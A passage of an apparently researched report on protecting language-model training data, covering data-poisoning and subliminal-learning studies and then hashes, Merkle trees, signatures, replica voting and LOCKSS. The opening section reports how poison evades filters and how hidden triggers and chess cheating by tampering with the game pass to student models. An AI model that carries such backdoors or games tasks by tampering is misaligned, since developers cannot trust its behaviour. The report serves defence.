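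Word-frequency checks and further AI judges then caught at most 5.8% of the remaining poisoned answers and flagged clean answers at a similar rate. By Banerjee and Aarne's arithmetic, an attacker needs only about 6% more examples to compensate for a filter that catches 5.8%. The same kinds of check had caught every example in a conventional backdoor dataset, so the low catch rate wasn't simply the result of bad filters.

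Filtering changed the trained models little. When the researchers removed a random tenth of the pro-Catholic answers as a control, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 64% of the time. When they filtered with a judge that knew the attack's target and method, the figure was 66%. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced it to 44%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped only one of the four attacks they tried it on.

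The attack requires a lot of access. Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and success depended on how much of the data was poisoned. A stranger with a few web pages couldn't poison enough of it, but a dishonest vendor could, and so could anyone who controlled the instructions given to a model that writes training data.

Later work has also weakened the claim that nobody can detect the poison. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which describes a very similar experiment, acknowledges that the answers still contain associations with the target, though they are often hard to notice. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that simple numerical representations of the text can reveal the topic of the hidden preference, even to an investigator who doesn't already know it. The method works on a whole dataset, so it may not tell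 a developer which answers to delete, but a developer can still use it to decide whether to reject a vendor's entire delivery.

Phantom Transfer developed from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and which leaves even less for someone reading the data to find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then use the rest to train a "student" that starts as a copy of the same base model. The student often begins to name the owl as its favourite animal.

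Researchers disagree about how far this matters outside the laboratory. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and generally faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this: after training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time, while one with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. But they also found that more distinct examples strengthened the effect, and that full training could still produce it, given far more data. Developers who generate very large datasets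 therefore can't rely on full training to protect them.

Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to be especially careful with data written by the model they are training, because they understand subliminal learning to work only between models with the same base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, preferences sometimes also passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. The effect between different models was much weaker. Among the students whose preference rose above that of every control model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and a different order of training data.

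*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's instructions push its internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce that push because this helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Part of the direction is specific to one model, so a different model learns it less reliably.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used number lists to pass on more worrying behaviour than a liking for owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the name was a man's. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Both students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to many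 possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. But plain text was enough to pass on a skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

When a model generated the data, a developer learns more by examining that model and the instructions it received than by rereading its output. This requires a record of which model wrote each example. If a model later proves untrustworthy, the developer can discard its work and have another model answer the same prompts. This takes computing time, but developers can rarely replace web pages or human ratings in the same way.

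## Detecting changed data with hashes and signatures

After a developer accepts a first copy of the data, including any poison that the filters missed, a program can record exactly what that copy contains. Any later edit then produces a mismatch, even if the new text looks harmless, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the text means. An intruder can still defeat the check by changing the record along with the data, or by changing the data after the check is over.

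### From shard hashes to a signed manifest

Ana, the data engineer, starts by hashing every shard as soon as the corpus is final. SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for each shard, so the hashes for HPLT 3.0's roughly 3,000 files would total less than 100 kilobytes.

Hashes alone would miss some kinds of tampering. If an intruder adds a 3,001st shard full of poisoned documents, the original 3,000 still match. A manifest therefore lists each file's name next to its hash. The checking program must confirm that every listed file is present and matches its hash, and that the folder contains no unlisted files.

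Ana then signs the manifest's hash. If someone changes a comma in one document, the shard containing it no longer matches the manifest. Changing the manifest to match the altered shard would invalidate her signature.

A valid signature doesn't show that a manifest is current, however. Suppose Ana's team finds poisoned pages in the March version of the corpus, removes them and signs a new manifest in April. If an intruder then restored the March shards and their manifest, the old data would pass all of these checks. Each training run's settings therefore need to specify the expected version, for example by including the hash of the April manifest.

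### A Merkle tree of four shards

To check one shard against a signed manifest, a machine needs the manifest's whole list of hashes. That list is only about 3 megabytes for 100,000 shards, but a list with one hash for each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would take up 310 gigabytes. A Merkle tree avoids the need for the whole list by repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left.

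A corpus of four shards has four hashes, h1, h2, h3 and h4. The program joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12. It does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, then joins h12 and h34 and hashes the result to get the root. Suppose the tides page is in shard 3 and an intruder changes the time of one high tide.

| Hash | Computed from | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | shard 1 | same |
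| h2 | shard 2 | same |
| h3 | shard 3 | different |
| h4 | shard 4 | same |
| h12 | h1 and h2 | same |
| h34 | h3 and h4 | different |
| root | h12 and h34 | different |

The edit changes only the hashes on the path from shard 3 to the root. Ana can therefore sign the 32-byte root instead of a manifest. When she makes a legitimate change to shard 3, she recomputes only three of the seven hashes before signing again.

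The tree also lets someone check one shard without the others. Suppose Ben runs a training machine and has only the signed root. Ana sends him shard 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4 and h12. He hashes the shard, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. If they match, shard 3 belongs to the corpus that Ana signed.

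A proof for a tree with *n* leaves needs about log₂ *n* hashes, because each doubling of the corpus adds one. For 100,000 shards, that is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. With one leaf for each of Olmo 3's web documents, the proof needs 34 hashes, a little over a kilobyte. An outside auditor who holds the root could use such a proof to confirm that a particular document was in the corpus, without receiving the rest.

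A carelessly built tree can give two different corpora the same root. In the simple tree above, a 64-byte file containing h1 followed by h2 has the hash h12, so a false corpus of two such files, one for each pair of shards, would have the same root as the real corpus of four shards. When a level has an odd number of hashes, some programs pair the last one with itself, and then a corpus of three shards has the same root as one that contains the third shard twice. An intruder could double that shard's weight in training without changing the root. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes a prototype that guards against such substitutions. It adds a label such as "leaf:" or "node:" before hashing, so the two kinds of hash can't be confused, and it includes each record's name or position in its leaf.

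### Finding the record that changed

An investigator can't tell from a hash mismatch in a 17-gigabyte shard which document changed. If the hash tree has a leaf for each document, a program can find the changed one by starting at the root and following the hashes that differ from those in the original tree. Nobody can reconstruct the original tree from its root, so the developer has to keep either the tree's hashes or a clean copy of the data from which to rebuild them.

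Ali and Cassioli built hash trees that follow a file's structure. In a table, each cell has its own leaf and each column its own smaller tree, so their program can report that the "label" column changed in row 412. For a model file, it can identify the altered block of weights. The program correctly identified the altered cell or block in every trial that changed a single value.

Inserting or deleting one row caused the program to flag unchanged rows, because each leaf includes a row number and every later row had moved. In a 20-row table, the program flagged between 12 and 16 rows in each column after a single insertion. Matching records by a permanent identifier instead of their position would probably avoid this. The flaw matters because an intruder who wants to poison a corpus is at least as likely to add documents as to edit them.

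The more detailed trees take longer to build. On tables with 50 rows, the column-wise tree took 4.1 times as long as a tree with one leaf per row when there were 3 columns, and 29.7 times as long when there were 30. For model files, the detailed tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long as a tree with one leaf per megabyte. All the files were synthetic and smaller than 2 megabytes, and each took less than a second. The largest table, with 8,000 cells, took 995 milliseconds. At that rate, making one leaf for each of 9.7 billion documents would take about two weeks. The prototype is written in JavaScript, however, and compiled code running on many processors would be much faster.

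Cell-level trees suit tables of ratings better than web text. Developers often store text with one document per line, and the prototype processes such files line by line, which is enough to identify the altered document. Ali and Cassioli also acknowledge that a signed list of hashes would locate a change just as well, and that the tree's compact root offers little advantage at the sizes they tested.

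They suggest judging how serious a change is by where it occurred. If a developer has already trained a model on a partner's data, finding two altered labels instead of thousands might justify only minor retraining. That is risky if somebody made the change deliberately, because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. The developer therefore needs to read the altered records as well as count them.

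### Keeping the reference out of the intruder's reach

If an unsigned manifest is stored in the same bucket as the shards, an intruder can alter the shards and update the manifest to match, and nothing in the bucket will show the change.

A signature prevents this only if the intruder can't obtain the private key or change how the signature is checked. If the training machine reads Ana's public key from the same bucket, the intruder can replace it with their own and sign the new manifest. If they can edit the training script, they can delete the check. The private key, the public key and the checking program therefore need protection from the accounts that can write to the data.

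The root is only 64 characters long, so it is easy to keep a second copy. Ana could put it in another team's code repository, give it to an auditor or print it on paper. To hide a change to the data, an intruder would then have to alter every copy that anyone might check. A developer could also put the root in an append-only log, where a later change to the entry would be detectable.

Ali and Cassioli put their root hash on a public blockchain because the administrator of an ordinary hash registry can quietly rewrite its entries. Using a blockchain means paying fees, but users don't have to trust a single operator. However, anybody can register any root hash, so the person checking still has to learn from another source which account belongs to the real publisher. The system also fails if someone steals the key to that account.

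### Checking again when the training job reads the data

Even a thorough check of a corpus on the day it arrives cannot detect changes made later, and a developer might not train on it for another three months. The NSA advises developers to verify a training database's certificate when a run opens the database. If verification fails, they should stop the training and audit the database for changes.

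Even a check at the start of a run can leave time for tampering, because large runs last for weeks and the job may not read shard 17 until the tenth day. Checking each shard as the job loads it is safer. The job should read the shard into memory, hash those bytes and train on the same bytes. If it hashes the file on disk and then opens it again for training, an intruder could swap the file in the brief interval between the two reads.

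Stopping a large run is expensive, so engineers will be tempted to switch off a check that raises false alarms. They can reduce the disruption by having the job load and hash the next few shards while it trains on the current one. The job then detects a mismatch before it runs out of verified data.

The check also has to cover the files the training job reads. Converting or tokenising a shard changes its hash, so each stage needs its own manifest. The tokenising program should verify the text before it starts and hash its output while writing it.

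### Sampling and full checks

Checking only a random sample of shards saves time but is unreliable when few shards have changed. If an intruder has altered *k* shards and a program checks a random share *f* of all the shards, the chance of finding at least one altered shard is approximately 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, provided that the corpus has many more than *k* shards. With 10 altered shards and a 1% sample, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

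| Altered shards | Chance that a 1% sample finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |

An intruder with 250 poisoned documents would therefore do better to put them in a few shards than in 250, although Souly and colleagues found that packing them together can weaken the attack.

Sampling individual documents instead of whole shards makes detection more likely. A 1% sample of documents has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250, even if they are all in one shard. But this method needs a hash for every document, and it may save little reading time because a program usually has to unpack much of a compressed shard to reach a few documents inside it.

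Repeated sampling will eventually detect a lasting change. Checking a fresh 1% sample of shards every day gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 altered shards within 30 days, but a model may already have trained on them by then.

Sampling has to save enough time to justify the risk of missing altered shards. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function, or roughly 330 megabytes a second at the slowest. At this speed, one processor would take 42 hours to hash HPLT 3.0's 50 terabytes. Shards can be hashed independently, so 100 processors could finish in about 25 minutes if storage could supply 33 gigabytes a second. The same processors would take 6.5 minutes to hash a 26% sample. Sampling would therefore save the developer less than 20 minutes, with a 5% chance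 of missing all 10 altered shards.

Sampling makes more sense for data that the developer rarely reads. Hashing the 7.2 petabytes of raw web archives behind HPLT 3.0 would take 100 processors two and a half days.

The training job has to read all of its data anyway, so a full check at that point adds only the time for hashing. Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is 24 terabytes, which a month-long run would read at an average of about 9 megabytes a second. A single processor could hash the data about 35 times faster than that, so hashing time is a poor reason to omit the check for a language model.

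### Hashing on the GPU

Hashing can be a burden when data moves faster, as with images or large model files. Some systems also send data straight from storage to the GPUs, the chips that do the training, bypassing the main processor that would normally check it. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, a software library that hashes data and checks signatures on the GPUs themselves.

For model files, its fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The gain was largest with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the method was at most 30 times as fast on the main test machine, because modern processors have special instructions that speed up that function.

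The team also tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. With 32 records in each batch, authenticating the texts on the main processor took up 76% of the time needed to load and prepare them. With Sentry, that share fell to 5%. For the images, it fell from 41% to 13%. These datasets are far smaller than a training corpus, so the percentages may not apply at that scale.

Training software shuffles records from different suppliers together, so a batch no longer corresponds to any one signed file. Sentry handles this with a lattice hash. It hashes each record separately and adds the result to a running total for that record's supplier. The total is the same whatever order the records arrive in. After a full pass through the data, Sentry compares each total with the one the supplier signed.

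A mismatched total reveals an altered record only after the model has trained on it. The developers of a large language model may make only one pass through most of its data, so they might not learn of the problem until the end of the run. The total also works only if the job reads every record exactly once. Olmo 3's training mix omitted some documents and repeated others, so its developers would have had to sign a separate total for that mix. If the job can check whole shards before shuffling them, it can reject an altered shard before the model trains on it.

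### Stolen and replaced keys

An intruder who steals Ana's private key can alter a shard, write a new manifest and sign it in her name. Every check that relies on her signature will then pass, so users of the data can detect the change only by comparing the new root with an independent record of the old one.

A hardware security module makes the key harder to steal, because it signs inside a separate device and doesn't release the key. The module doesn't help if an intruder takes over the account that sends it manifests to sign. Automated jobs are particularly exposed to this, since nobody looks at what they submit. Sentry copies the signing key into GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the signing is secure.

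If a signing key is stolen, the developer has to stop trusting it, but signatures made before the theft are still genuine. The date in a signed manifest can't distinguish them from forgeries, because the thief can write any date. The developer needs outside evidence that a manifest existed before the theft, such as an entry in an append-only log or a Merkle root that an auditor received earlier.

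Key rotation, which means replacing keys on a regular schedule, limits how long an undetected thief can use a stolen key. Signing with the new key is quick because Ana doesn't have to hash the corpus again. She verifies the old signature on the root, then signs the same root with her new key. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU took about 9 milliseconds to produce one signature.

Withdrawing the old key takes more work. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that if an attacker can forge the certificates that identify websites and software publishers under an old root key, every machine that still trusts that key is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. A training cluster is exposed in the same way if one forgotten machine still accepts Ana's old key.

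### Quantum-resistant signatures and the December 2026 disclosure

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break many of the signature schemes in use today, including RSA and ECDSA, the scheme Sentry uses. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but the White House budget office (OMB) has told civilian agencies to prepare for one. Its June memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), schedules the replacement of key exchange in the most important systems by 2030 and of signatures in 2031.

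Encryption is more urgent than signing because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them years later, whereas someone who forges a signature in 2035 can't use it to poison a model trained in 2027. But developers reuse corpora for years, so they need to re-sign the manifests before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, an old signature will no longer prove that a manifest is authentic, even if it is valid.

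This timetable already looks slow. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

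The statement doesn't specify any algorithms, so developers can't tell from it whether the signatures on their manifests are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to infer the answer from the NSA's accompanying guidance. Hurst concluded from the same guidance that the public wording doesn't settle the matter. Both support a faster migration anyway. Under the guidance that Valsorda quotes, operators should record which algorithms each system uses for signatures and certificates, which a developer would need to know before replacing anything.

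NIST has standardised two post-quantum signature schemes that suit this purpose. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. Regenscheid (2026) describes it as the conservative design in slides for NIST, while OMB lists its drawbacks as slower signing and signatures of tens of kilobytes.

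Those drawbacks hardly matter for a manifest, since one signature can cover tens of terabytes. SLH-DSA is also attractive because its security rests on a hash function, which the manifest already depends on. Signature size would matter if a developer signed every document separately. At 10 kilobytes each, signatures for 9.7 billion documents would take 97 terabytes, well over twice the size of Olmo 3's web text. The developer can avoid this by signing only the root of a Merkle tree.

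In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which the two companies say is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme, this way would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. But the group expects the attack to improve, and encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly.

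A developer could follow that advice by signing each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and requiring both signatures to be valid. OMB warns that hybrid systems are complex and use more resources, but much of that difficulty comes from getting different computers to agree on a method during a live connection, which is much harder than putting two signatures on one root.

The manifest can also state which hash function and signature schemes it uses, so that the developer can change them later. The checking program should accept only schemes on an approved list, because otherwise an intruder could submit a manifest signed with an old scheme that they know how to forge. Even if someone learns to forge Ana's signature, a changed shard will not match a root that she gave an auditor earlier, as long as the hash function remains secure.

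## Keeping several copies and comparing them

When shard 17 fails its hash check, the developer needs a copy that the same change did not affect. Whether the change affected a copy depends on how and when the storage system made that copy.

### What each kind of copy does with a poisoned write

Suppose an intruder logs in at noon with a stolen password and saves a version of shard 17 that contains 250 poisoned documents.

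Live replication copies every write to other disks or sites, usually within seconds. If someone poisons a shard at noon, every replica holds the poisoned version by 12:01. If a disk fails that night, the service will restore the poisoned version.

A backup is a separate copy that a program makes at intervals, often on another system or on tape. If someone poisons the data today, last night's backup is clean but tonight's will contain the poison. If the program overwrites backups after 30 days, the last clean one will be gone in a month. Someone who has only a password can't reach a tape on a shelf, but tapes are hard to check. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) points out that somebody has to fetch each tape, mount it and put it back, and that both the handling and the reading can damage it. An insider's tampering may therefore go unnoticed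 for longer on an offline copy than on an online one.

A snapshot preserves the storage as it was at one moment. Many systems store only the changes since the previous snapshot, so daily snapshots of a finished corpus take up almost no extra space until somebody edits it. This morning's snapshot still contains the clean shard 17. Amazon Web Services recommends this kind of protection in *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, which advises customers to keep versions of both their training data and their models, and lists having no rollback plan as a common mistake.

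A snapshot helps only if the developer keeps it for longer than the attack stays hidden. If a developer keeps snapshots for 90 days and an attack is discovered on day 200, every remaining snapshot contains the poison. Microsoft's exposed storage link worked for nearly three years before Wiz reported it, so even a year of snapshots might not have gone back far enough. A developer can avoid this problem by permanently keeping one snapshot of each version that a model trained on. This requires few snapshots, because a finished corpus rarely changes.

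Erasure coding cuts a file into *m* pieces and computes extra ones, so that any *m* of the *n* resulting pieces can rebuild the file. With 10 original pieces and 4 extra, the file takes up 1.4 times its normal space and survives the loss of any four pieces. Three full copies take up three times the normal space and survive the loss of two. But the system encodes whatever it receives, so after the noon write all 14 pieces come from the poisoned shard.

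Erasure coding helps if the intruder bypasses the normal write process and alters pieces at one of the storage sites. With a trusted hash for each piece, the developer can discard up to four altered pieces and rebuild the shard from any ten good ones. Without hashes, the software also has to identify the altered pieces, and it is guaranteed to correct at most two.

### How many copies are enough

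If someone alters one of a developer's two copies of a data shard, comparing them will show that they differ, but without another record the developer can't tell which is the original. Reading the passages that differ may identify the altered copy if one of them is gibberish. But a careful intruder would write plausible text and reset the file's date to hide the change.

The number of copies needed depends on what else the developer can trust. Let *f* be the largest number of copies that an attacker could alter.

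With a trusted hash, *f* + 1 copies are enough. Even if an attacker alters *f* of them, one still matches the hash, and the developer can restore the others from it. Two copies therefore protect against the alteration of one. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* sets out the general rule that a system needs only one more part than the number that might break, provided that a broken part always stops in a way that others can detect. The same rule applies here because the hash lets the developer detect an altered copy.

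Without a trusted hash, a developer can compare the copies and accept the version that most of them share. In the worst case, an attacker makes the same change to *f* copies. The clean copies must outnumber the altered ones, so the developer needs at least *f* + 1 clean copies and 2*f* + 1 in total. Three copies protect against one altered copy, and five protect against two. This works only if the developer can trust the program that compares the copies.

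If no such program exists, the organisations or machines holding the copies have to agree among themselves, and one of them may lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, models the parties as generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some are traitors. It proves that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

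Three parties are too few even when only one is dishonest. Suppose a publisher sends the root of a new corpus to sites in Oslo and Lyon, and the sites compare what they received. Oslo received the April root, but Lyon reports receiving the March root. Oslo can't tell whether Lyon is lying or the publisher sent them different roots. Adding a site in Porto solves the problem. If Lyon is lying, Oslo and Porto both have the April root and outvote Lyon. If the publisher is lying, all three sites are honest, so they share the same three reports and can apply the same rule to them.

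Digital signatures make this lie harder to tell, because Lyon can't forge the publisher's signature on a root that the publisher never sent. But slow replies can still make 3*f* + 1 holders necessary. Suppose *f* of the *n* holders may never answer. Anyone collecting answers then has to decide after receiving *n* − *f* of them. The missing holders might be honest but slow, in which case *f* of the answers received could be false. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest answers, which outnumber the false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. With four holders and one liar, at least two of the first three answers are honest.

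Not all of those holders need the full data. *Asynchronous BFT Storage with 2t+1 Data Replicas* (Cachin, Dobre and Vukolić, 2013) describes a system that stores hashes and other small records on 3*f* + 1 servers but the data on only 2*f* + 1. To tolerate one dishonest server of each kind, it needs four sets of small records and three full copies. For a corpus the size of HPLT 3.0, storing three full copies instead of four saves 50 terabytes. The paper also proves that such a system needs at least 2*f* + 1 data copies even if servers can only crash and never send false responses, because a writer can't tell a crashed server from a slow one and so can't wait for all of them to confirm.

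Special hardware can also lower the number of holders needed. According to *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), several designs need only 2*f* + 1 holders in total if each holder has a small trusted component that keeps working correctly even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

A developer storing a finished corpus rarely needs these more elaborate arrangements, because it writes the corpus once, can wait until every site confirms that it has a complete copy, and can check each copy against a signed root. None of the thresholds protects against a poisoned write that looks legitimate. Cachin and colleagues assume that every authorised writer is honest, but the system would treat an intruder with Ana's password as an authorised writer.

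### The odds with three copies

The thresholds measure how many alterations a system can survive, but not how likely those alterations are. The following numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often intruders alter stored training data. Suppose there are three copies, an attacker has a 5% chance of altering each copy in a year, and altering one doesn't help the attacker alter the others.

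If each of three copies independently has a 5% chance of being altered, the chance that all three are altered is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance that exactly two are altered is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.71%. The total chance that a majority of the copies are altered is therefore about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk to a single copy.

A common-cause failure is a single event that compromises all the copies at once. If there is a 2% chance that the attacker steals an administrator's account with access to all three, the chance of a bad majority rises from 0.725% to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or 2.7%.

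| Outcome in a year | Independent copies | With a 2% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy altered | 14% | 16% |
| A majority altered | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| All three altered | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Most of the risk now comes from the common cause, so adding copies does little to reduce the total. Going from three copies to five lowers the chance of a bad majority only from 2.7% to 2.1%. Keeping three copies and halving the common-cause risk to 1% would lower it to 1.7%, without any extra storage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in geographically separate places, which helps if there is a fire. Separate accounts and keys matter more against an intruder, who could otherwise use one administrator account to alter the copies at every site.

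Extra copies can increase the danger if nobody compares them. If attacks on each copy are independent and succeed 5% of the time, a training job that reads one unchecked copy faces the same 5% risk as it would with no other copies. But if different jobs read three different copies, the attacker has a 14% chance of poisoning at least one of them.

A developer can reduce the risk further by stopping whenever any copy disagrees, instead of accepting the majority version. An attack then goes unnoticed only when all three copies contain the same change, which reduces the independent risk from 0.7% to 0.01%. The developer would have to investigate more often, but in this example every disagreement means that somebody has altered a copy. With the common-cause failure included, the risk falls only from 2.7% to 2.0%.

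Baker and colleagues found the same weakness in a mathematical model of archives that lose data by accident. In the model, a copy fails after an average time *M* and takes a time *R* to repair. With *r* copies, the average time before all of them are bad at once is

*M* × (*αM*/*R*)^(*r* − 1)

The factor *α* is 1 if the copies fail independently and approaches 0 the more one failure raises the chance of another. Each extra copy multiplies the archive's expected lifetime by *αM*/*R*. In their example, a disk fails once in 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to restore, so an extra independent copy multiplies the lifetime by 4.2 million. At the strongest correlation they consider reasonable, an extra copy multiplies it by only ten.

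The formula assumes that someone notices each failure immediately. In a model of two copies with hidden damage that nobody looked for, the average time to data loss was 32 years. Checking three times a year raised it to more than 6,000 years, assuming independent failures. In simulations of library collections, *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (2019) found that three copies with a yearly check were safer than five without one.

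These intervals suit slow decay, which affects one copy at a time and does no harm until the last good copy is gone, but a poisoned shard can do harm the first time a model trains on it.

### How libraries compare copies under attack

The most developed design for comparing copies under attack comes from libraries. LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) is a Stanford University project that lets libraries keep their own copies of online journals instead of relying on the publishers' websites. Librarians worried that a government, a company or the publisher might quietly rewrite an article. Testing began in 1999 and involved about 50 libraries. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) later proposed a new way to compare the copies.

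Publishers did not sign their articles or supply manifests, so there was no trusted hash to check against. The designers also didn't want to depend on anyone keeping a signing key secret for decades. Each library's computer therefore regularly polls other libraries about its own copy of, for example, one year of a journal. In the simulated version, it polled about every three months.

The computer picks 20 libraries at random from a list of recent contacts and asks each to hash its copy. The hash has to include values that are new for each poll, so a library can't reuse a hash it saved before its copy changed. An attacker can get around this by keeping both the clean and the altered versions and choosing which one to hash for each poll, and the designers assumed that attackers would do so.

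The computer needs at least ten valid replies. If no more than three of them disagree with its library's copy, the copy passes. If no more than three agree, the computer treats its copy as damaged, downloads a replacement from a library that disagreed, and counts the votes again using the new version. Any result in between sets off an alarm, and a person has to investigate.

Close votes are suspicious because ordinary disk errors damage one copy at a time, so the result is nearly always lopsided. Many copies with the same alteration suggest an attack. To replace an article without raising an alarm, an attacker must control nearly all the votes in the sample, at least 17 if all 20 libraries reply.

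The protocol also slows attacks. An attacker can't force a library to hold a poll, so must wait for the next one. Every participant must prove it has done a certain amount of computation, which came to about six hours per poll for a library with 20 invited voters. After each successful poll, the library removes the voters who decided the result from its contact list. It replaces them with newly discovered libraries that voted correctly and some from a list of "friends" that its staff choose. The friends matter because dishonest libraries recommend one another as contacts and could otherwise fill the list over the years.

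Maniatis and colleagues tested the design by simulating 1,000 libraries. The attacker controlled some of them from the start, had unlimited computing power and knew all the protocol's settings. For up to 20 simulated years, the attacker's libraries voted honestly while they got onto other libraries' contact lists. They then attacked until a close vote raised the first alarm or 10 years had passed. The researchers counted the damage as irrecoverable once more than half of all copies were bad, including those the attacker controlled at the start.

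When each poll brought in friends equal to 10% of the contact list, an attacker who controlled 34% of the libraries or fewer never caused irrecoverable damage. With 35% to 40% of the libraries, the highest share tested, the attacker succeeded in at most 12% of runs. When friends were only 4% of the list, irrecoverable damage became possible once the attacker controlled about 23% of the libraries.

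Below these limits, the attack barely spread. An attacker who began with 34% of the libraries increased a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by at most 2.7 percentage points. One who began with 8% had to behave well for more than 16 years before attacking, and then damaged only another 0.8% of the copies. The protocol doesn't help readers at a library the attacker already controls, so at the 34% level about a third of readers could still get a bad copy.

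False alarms were also rare. Even when each copy suffered unnoticed damage once every five years, far more often than in the real test, the average library had a false alarm about once every 120 years.

The simulations also showed that an attacker with about 60 machines could call so many polls that the 1,000 honest libraries had no time to finish their own. This would set off alarms after about nine months, but until then damaged copies would go unrepaired. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a later paper by Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, describes a redesigned protocol that limits how many requests each library considers. By then about 80 libraries were using LOCKSS. In simulations of the new version, an attacker had to cut off communication among most of the libraries for months to have a significant effect.

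### What a developer can borrow from LOCKSS

A developer with three copies of a corpus has no large population of copies to sample, and can't wait three months for the next poll. It also has a signed root, which the libraries lacked. Giuli and colleagues acknowledge that reliable signatures or write-once storage would allow checks that take less work, but would still keep the polls in case a key leaked or someone mishandled the storage. For the same reason, a developer can compare its copies with one another as well as with the root. If an intruder steals Ana's key, alters one copy and signs a new manifest for it, the other copies won't match that manifest.

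The LOCKSS rule on close votes is also useful because automatic repair can spread poisoned data. If a program always overwrites the minority version, an attacker who alters two of three copies can cause it to overwrite the third. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a faulty or compromised repair program can itself introduce hidden damage. A developer could let the program replace a single shard that fails its hash check, but require a person to investigate if many shards differ or the copies have conflicting manifests.

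Each library in LOCKSS collects the journal from the publisher separately, so agreement among the libraries' copies is some evidence that they all received the same articles. But a developer normally makes all its copies from one accepted corpus, so agreement among those copies is no evidence that the corpus was clean when it was copied.

### Copies held by an outside auditor

Even if a developer gives each copy to a different team, all the teams work for the same company. A senior insider may be able to order changes to every copy and then have the evidence removed.

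Suppose an insider adds poisoned documents to shard 17 in March, a model trains on it in April, and the insider puts the clean shard back in May. Investigators who examine the company's storage in June will find nothing wrong. But if an outside auditor took a full copy in April, the investigators can compare it with the June version and find the extra documents. The insider can't erase that evidence without also compromising the auditor.

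Keeping a full copy costs more than keeping only the April root, but it lets investigators study the poisoned documents, search for more of them and work out which models might have been trained on them. If the auditor unknowingly accepted poisoned data and a backdoor turns up two years later, the copy will still contain the documents that caused it.

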